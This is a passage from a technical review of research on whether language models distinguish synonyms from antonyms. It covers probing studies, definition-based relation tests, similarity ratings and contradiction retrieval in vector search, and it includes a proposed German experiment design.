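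The effect of prototypes placed before a long pretraining run would therefore probably fade. The risk is smaller if they come between pretraining and fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is short. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), which used algorithmic data, reports benefits that persisted through fine-tuning. In the image experiments, mixing the prototypes into the real data also raised accuracy, and combining this with a separate first phase usually worked best.

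### An experiment for the original proposal

A direct test would use German, since the errors that prompted the proposal were in German, and would start from a pretrained model such as XLM-RoBERTa. The first step is to divide GermaNet's antonyms and synonyms into training and test sets. Connected words have to stay in the same set to avoid the leak that Church and colleagues found in random splits.

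For each training pair, a program would then generate sentence pairs that require different answers, some with an antonym, some with an antonym and a negation, and some with a synonym. German speakers would check the sentences before training. The study would compare five versions of the model, all fine-tuned on the same real data:

1. one with no additional training;
2. one that first trains on the same number of ordinary inference pairs;
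3. one that first trains on the generated pairs with their labels shuffled;
4. one that first trains on the generated pairs with correct labels;
5. one that trains on the correct pairs first and keeps seeing them during fine-tuning.

The second and third versions correspond to the controls in the traffic-sign study and would show whether extra training alone explains a gain. The researchers should repeat each run with several random seeds and vary the amount of real data, for example from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs, because the image method helped mainly when data was scarce.

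People should write the test sentences, using only the reserved words, rather than the program that wrote the training sentences. With 500 antonym pairs and a true accuracy of about 70%, a score would be uncertain by roughly four points either way, so the test would easily detect a ten-point improvement but not a one-point improvement. The test also needs an equal number of synonym pairs, to detect a model that just answers "contradiction" more often. If accuracy rose only for opposites in the training examples, the model would have memorised those pairs. The proposal would have worked if accuracy also rose for the reserved words, without the model labelling more synonyms as contradictions.

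## What current models know without injection

Most of the models in the previous sections are small by 2026 standards and were trained on far less text than current ones. XLM-RoBERTa already gained nothing from synset prediction, which suggests that enough pretraining can make a wordnet redundant.

Whether newer models still need help with synonyms and antonyms depends on what a test measures. A classifier may be able to tell from a model's hidden states that *open* and *closed* are opposites, even if the model answers incorrectly when asked how the words are related. The model may also fail to conclude that "The shop is open" conflicts with "The shop is closed". Training RoBERTa on definitions made synonyms and antonyms much easier to tell apart from its hidden states, but its MNLI score barely changed.

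### Reading the relation from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's hidden states to find out what information they contain. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, probed three models that predict the next word. Pythia has 70 million parameters, GPT-2 has 124 million and Llama 3.1 has 8 billion. The procedure had four steps:

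1. A program drew 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms from WordNet, and 1,000 unrelated pairs.
2. It divided them so that no word occurred in both the training and the test data.
3. It put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "A and B are connected".
4. For every layer, it averaged the hidden states of the whole sentence, and a linear classifier learned to choose among the five labels.

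Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer.

| | Pythia | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Hyponyms | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Hypernyms | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonyms | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Unrelated | 55% | 68% | 93% |

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the scores slightly. Averaged over all layers, Llama scored 91% on antonyms and 72% on synonyms. Antonyms were the easiest relation for every model by both measures, which is surprising given the old complaint about antonym errors. Synonyms were the hardest at the best layer, but Llama's average across layers was lower for hypernyms (66%). The scores don't show which wrong labels the missed synonym pairs received, so some may have been labeled antonyms.

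Two things probably inflate the figure for antonyms. WordNet's antonyms include pairs like *happy* and *unhappy*, where the prefix reveals the answer. The probe had also partly adapted to its three sentences. When the researchers tested the Llama probe on a new one, "A occurs with B", its average accuracy across layers and relations fell from 72% to 47%, although the best layer still did well.

Diera and Scherp then looked for the parts of the hidden state that carry each relation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list (here 32,768). For each relation in Llama, they selected the 256 features with the most weight in the probe. Deleting a relation's features changed the probe's answer for 62% of antonym pairs but only 24% of synonym pairs. Adding the antonym features to unrelated pairs raised the share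 that the probe classified as antonyms by 79 percentage points. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect.

Llama therefore seems to encode antonymy compactly and synonymy more diffusely. But all these experiments used a probe to evaluate the results, so they don't show that Llama relies on the same features when it writes an answer.

The study also compared words using the older method, cosine similarity between their hidden states. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama, synonym pairs, antonym pairs and mixed pairs were almost equally similar. Similarity alone would therefore miss Llama's distinction between synonyms and antonyms, which the probe detected almost perfectly.

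In July 2026 Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, reported very different results for the same Llama model. Their hypothesis was that the synonyms of any given word occupy one region of the vector space, its antonyms another, its hypernyms a third, and so on. For words *w* and *v* with hidden states *e*_w and *e*_v, their probe computes a score for each relation *r*,

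*z*ᵣ = *e*_w · (*W*ᵣ *e*_v),

where *W*ᵣ is a matrix learned in training, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe can succeed only if a flat boundary, whose position depends on *w*, separates the words that stand in relation *r* to *w* from the rest.

Cao and colleagues took only the nouns from 352 American articles in which annotators had marked the WordNet sense of every noun, verb, adjective and adverb. They always paired nouns from different sentences, and had 137 antonym pairs of senses, 1,637 synonym pairs, about 3,570 hypernym pairs and 500,000 unrelated pairs. Again, no word occurred in both training and test data. The scores are F1 minus the F1 of the same probe trained on random vectors, so zero means the hidden states contributed nothing.

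| | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | .10 | .12 | .08 | .10 |
| Antonyms | .16 | .07 | .04 | .15 |
| Hypernyms | .12 | .23 | .19 | .25 |
| Wholes (*body* for *leg*) | .14 | .17 | .17 | .27 |
| Unrelated | .36 | .42 | .28 | .46 |

FastText is a set of static word vectors. ModernBERT is a recent masked language model with 395 million parameters. LLaDA, a diffusion model as large as Llama, fills in hidden words over several rounds.

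None of the models has a clear region for synonyms. Llama is no better at antonyms than fastText, which doesn't use the sentence at all. Cao and colleagues suggest that antonymy depends on the particular words as well as their meanings, and that a static vector fully preserves the word's identity. They take the synonym result as evidence against the view that a word's meaning can be learned entirely from its contexts.

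Llama's hidden states give 98% accuracy on antonyms in the March study but a score close to zero in the July study, partly because the scores aren't on the same scale. Errors on rare relations lower F1 sharply when there are half a million unrelated pairs. The July study also used only nouns and took its main results from the last layer. The most important difference is probably that Llama processed both words in one sentence in March, so its attention could compare them before the probe was applied. In July it processed each word separately, so the probe had to compare them.

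If that is the reason, Llama computes the relation between two words when they appear together and doesn't store it in the position of each word. This is good enough for inference, because the model processes premise and hypothesis together, but it's a problem for search systems, which encode every text separately.

### Asking the model

*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) tested whether 17 language models could identify the relation between two words from their definitions. It used definitions because word pairs can be ambiguous, as *day* and *night* are, and because the way words occur together in text can give away their relation. For example, a model received the definitions of *day* and *night* without either word, and had to answer with a digit from 1 to 5 for hypernym, hyponym, whole, part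 or antonym. It then received the same definitions in the opposite order. An answer counted only if both replies were correct and consistent with each other, which for antonyms means "antonym" both times.

The 3,069 pairs came from linked wordnets. Only 78 were antonyms, and synonyms were left out because they share a definition. The table shows F1 for some of the models, with zero and five examples in the prompt.

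| | Antonyms, no examples | Antonyms, five examples | Hypernyms, no examples | Hypernyms, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | .05 | .31 | .05 | .00 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | .57 | .67 | .71 | .69 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | .28 | .28 | .01 | .22 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | .55 | .42 | .50 | .38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .72 | .46 | .72 | .51 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | .44 | .48 | .68 | .54 |
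| Small trained classifier | .24 | .24 | .49 | .49 |

No model averaged more than 0.5 over the three relations, and on parts and wholes none beat the small classifier trained on vectors of the definitions.

The models again did best on antonyms. With five examples, the average model got 73% of the antonym pairs right in both orders, compared with 18% of the hypernym pairs and 4% of the part-whole pairs. The F1 scores for antonyms are much lower than 73% because the models also labeled other pairs as antonyms. They gave consistent but wrong answers on about 17% of the hypernym pairs, and 64% of those answers were "antonym". A typical model therefore mislabeled roughly 250 of the 2,332 hypernym pairs as antonyms, compared with about 57 antonym pairs it labeled correctly.

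Cao and colleagues explain this by the fact that antonyms are alike in most respects and differ in one. A model that detects both the likeness and the difference between *bird* and *animal*, but not that one includes the other, will rate "antonym" the most plausible of the five labels. These models seldom miss an antonym but mislabel other pairs as antonyms, which is nearly the reverse of the complaint that started the research on injection.

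The test probably understates what the models can do. The researchers switched off reasoning to treat all models alike, and the models answered with a single digit, so they couldn't work through the problem first. The researchers also had no human baseline, so it's unclear whether 0.72 is a poor score. People often disagree with WordNet about how two nouns are related, and they might find the definitions hard to classify too. However, the models may have seen WordNet's definitions during pretraining, which could have raised their scores.

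Larger models usually did better, but not always. Gemma's antonym score rose from .05 at 12 billion parameters to .57 at 31 billion, while Aya Expanse's, a multilingual model's, fell from .45 at 8 billion to .24 at 32 billion.

The definitions were in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese, in every combination. Sets that included German were available, but Cao and colleagues chose Greek because it added another script and another branch of the language family. The choice of language made little difference. For the seven models that beat random guessing both with and without examples, the standard deviation across the 25 language combinations was 6% to 19% of the average score. German has far more text online than Greek or Romanian, so there is no obvious reason why models should do worse in German, but the study didn't test it.

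### Agreement with human judgements

Diera and Scherp cite a 2024 evaluation by Cao, Yamada and colleagues in which pretrained models did much worse than people on nearly every kind of relation. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on similarity in general. It uses 659 word pairs that people rated separately for similarity (as between *dog* and *wolf*) and relatedness (as between *dog* and *bone*). The figures are Spearman correlations with those ratings.

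| | Similarity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| BERT vectors, cosine | .23 | .24 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large, cosine | .35 | .18 |
| WordNet distance measure | .62 | −.37 |
| Trained scorer | .67 | .51 |

The WordNet measure compares the depth of two words in the hierarchy with the depth of their nearest shared hypernym. If both words are at level 10 and the shared hypernym is at level 9, the score is 2 × 9 / (10 + 10) = 0.9. This simple formula matched human judgments of similarity far better than a commercial embedding model's vectors did.

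The vectors contain more information than their cosine captures, though. The scorer in the last row is a small network that takes the OpenAI vectors of both words as input. It learned from 71,346 pairs that three language models had rated for similarity and relatedness, so much of its agreement with people must come from those models' ratings. It also received eight numbers from WordNet, which may account for some of the agreement. The WordNet measure doesn't solve the antonym problem either, because *love* and *hate* are close together in the hierarchy.

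### Using the relation in inference

None of these studies tested whether a model can recognize that two sentences contradict each other. A model that can label *open* and *closed* as antonyms probably uses this knowledge when it compares two sentences about a shop, but the probes and the definition test don't show that it does.

Standard inference datasets such as SNLI and MNLI are a weak test of whether a model knows opposites. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026), a study of searching for contradictions, cites earlier findings that a model can solve part of such a dataset from the hypothesis alone. The people who wrote the contradictions left traces of their task in the wording, so a high score can come from recognising what a contradiction usually looks like.

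Diagnostic sets like the one in GLUE should be more informative, but AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) found in a survey that their developers have never agreed on which phenomena to cover. A 2010 scheme had a category for "semantic opposition", tried out on 90 sentence pairs. GLUE's set and its Arabic counterpart have no category for opposites in general, and the Chinese set has only a broad one for word meaning. AL Jallad et al. mark five of the 21 benchmarks they compare as having a diagnostic set, and the German one isn't among them. A multilingual benchmark offers test sets in 40 languages, but its makers translated them automatically from English and warn that the translations are noisy.

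The studies above also don't adequately test opposites that depend on context, such as *old* and *new*, which are opposites for cars but not for people. The March study gives Llama a fixed word pair in a neutral sentence, where it can't matter whether the subject is a person or a car. The July study has real contexts but no adjectives. The October study uses definitions, which would suit this test because each one specifies a sense, but it has only 22 adjective pairs. None of the three studies scores rare opposites separately.

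### Opposites in vector search

Search systems based on sentence embeddings compute the vectors of stored texts before anyone enters a query, so the model can't compare *open* with *closed* as Llama apparently can.

For single words, Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, plotted the cosine similarities of synonym and antonym pairs in several kinds of vector, including those of OpenAI's embedding models. In each, the two distributions looked much alike. A shallow neural network could still separate the pairs using the vectors themselves. On words absent from its training data, its accuracy was 65% with word2vec, 70% with BERT's input vectors and 85% with text-embedding-3-large. (The usual random split, which lets words recur, raised the accuracy with text-embedding-3-large to 91%.) A linear classifier got 52%, close to chance. The newer vectors evidently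 contain much more information about opposition than the old ones, but cosine similarity doesn't show it.

Sentences cause similar trouble, especially long ones. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, another sentence-embedding model. Two sentences about a grant programme, one with funding that "may be available" and the other with funding that "may very well be available", have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them should lower the similarity, but in this single example it rises to 0.98.

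Vector search handles synonyms better than word matching does. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), the researchers had a language model replace the key terms of a small test collection with synonyms, scientific names or, if necessary, more general terms. The performance of BM25, the standard word-matching method, fell by more than 89%, while that of the Qwen3 embedding model fell by 38.9%. So the embedding model has learned from text to connect many equivalent words.

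Searching for contradictions is harder because of how cosine similarity works, however well a model knows its words. Banerjee and Usbeck give the example of three sentences about a town's population. In the first it is 1,200, the second paraphrases the first, and in the third it is 1,400, so the first two both contradict the third. If high cosine similarity meant contradiction, the first two would both have to lie near the third. They would then lie near each other and be wrongly treated as contradictory. Synonym and antonym training cannot solve this problem for plain cosine similarity.

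Their method, MOLDCAST, adds a second quantity to the cosine similarity. An encoder describes each text by *n* slots. Slot *c* has a commitment *a*, between 0 and 1, for whether the text says anything on that point, and a value *v* for what it says. The clash between a query *q* and a passage *d* is

*K* = (1/*n*) Σ *a*_q *a*_d |*v*_q − *v*_d|²,

with the sum running over the slots. Suppose there is one slot, both texts commit to it fully, and the query's value is 0.2. A paraphrase with the same value has a clash of 0, and a contradicting sentence with a value of 0.9 has a clash of 0.49. If their cosine similarities to the query are 0.97 and 0.96 and the clash has a weight of 1, the contradiction wins by 1.45 to 0.97.

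MOLDCAST did about as well as SparseCL, the best earlier method, on the existing tests, in which GPT-4 had written most of the contradictions. The researchers then replaced the learned part of every query with an average, so that this part of the score no longer depended on the query. MOLDCAST kept 79% to 95% of its gain over cosine similarity, and SparseCL kept 28% to 79%. Both had largely learned to recognise the style of GPT-4's contradictions, much as inference models can learn to predict labels from the hypothesis alone.

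They therefore built a test in which style gives no clue to the right answer. It uses pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, where one version supports a claim and the other refutes it. A program paraphrased each version by translating it into German and back, and these paraphrases served as the queries, so every sentence is the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to another. The table shows how often each method ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one, for 3,932 queries.

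| | Contradiction ranked first |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1.2% |
| SparseCL | 12.1% |
| MOLDCAST | 39.9% |

Choosing between the two sentences at random would score 50%, so even MOLDCAST still tends to pick the sentence that agrees. All three rows use vectors from bge-base, a small embedding model, and a larger one might do better. But size alone seems unlikely to solve the problem, since *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* found that even the best of the newer models was little better than chance at rejecting contradictory near-copies.

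The result is little evidence about antonyms in particular, because the edit changed a number in 61% of the queries and a name in 21%. Only 17% involved other wording, such as "positive" reviews becoming "negative" ones. MOLDCAST mostly learned to represent which numbers a sentence contains, and only crudely, since it treats 6 as no closer to 7 than to 90.

This matters in practice for medical search. At TREC 2025, an annual evaluation of search systems, one task was to find research abstracts that support a given medical statement and others that contradict it. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists F1 scores of up to 68 out of 100 for supporting evidence. For contradicting evidence, the highest score it lists is 15.7, and its own team placed second with 8.6. Human assessors checked eight systems and found that three had retrieved no valid contradictions.

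In Sahoo and colleagues' development results, an explicit negation filter seems to account for most of the performance of both word matching and vector search, although they blame vector search for losing negation and recommend word matching instead. On 64 contradicted claims, word matching alone had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.109. This rose to 0.750 when they searched deeper and kept only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of". Vector search with the same filter scored 0.766. The filter also limits what the system can find, because it discards any study that contradicts a claim by reporting a decrease where the claim has an increase.
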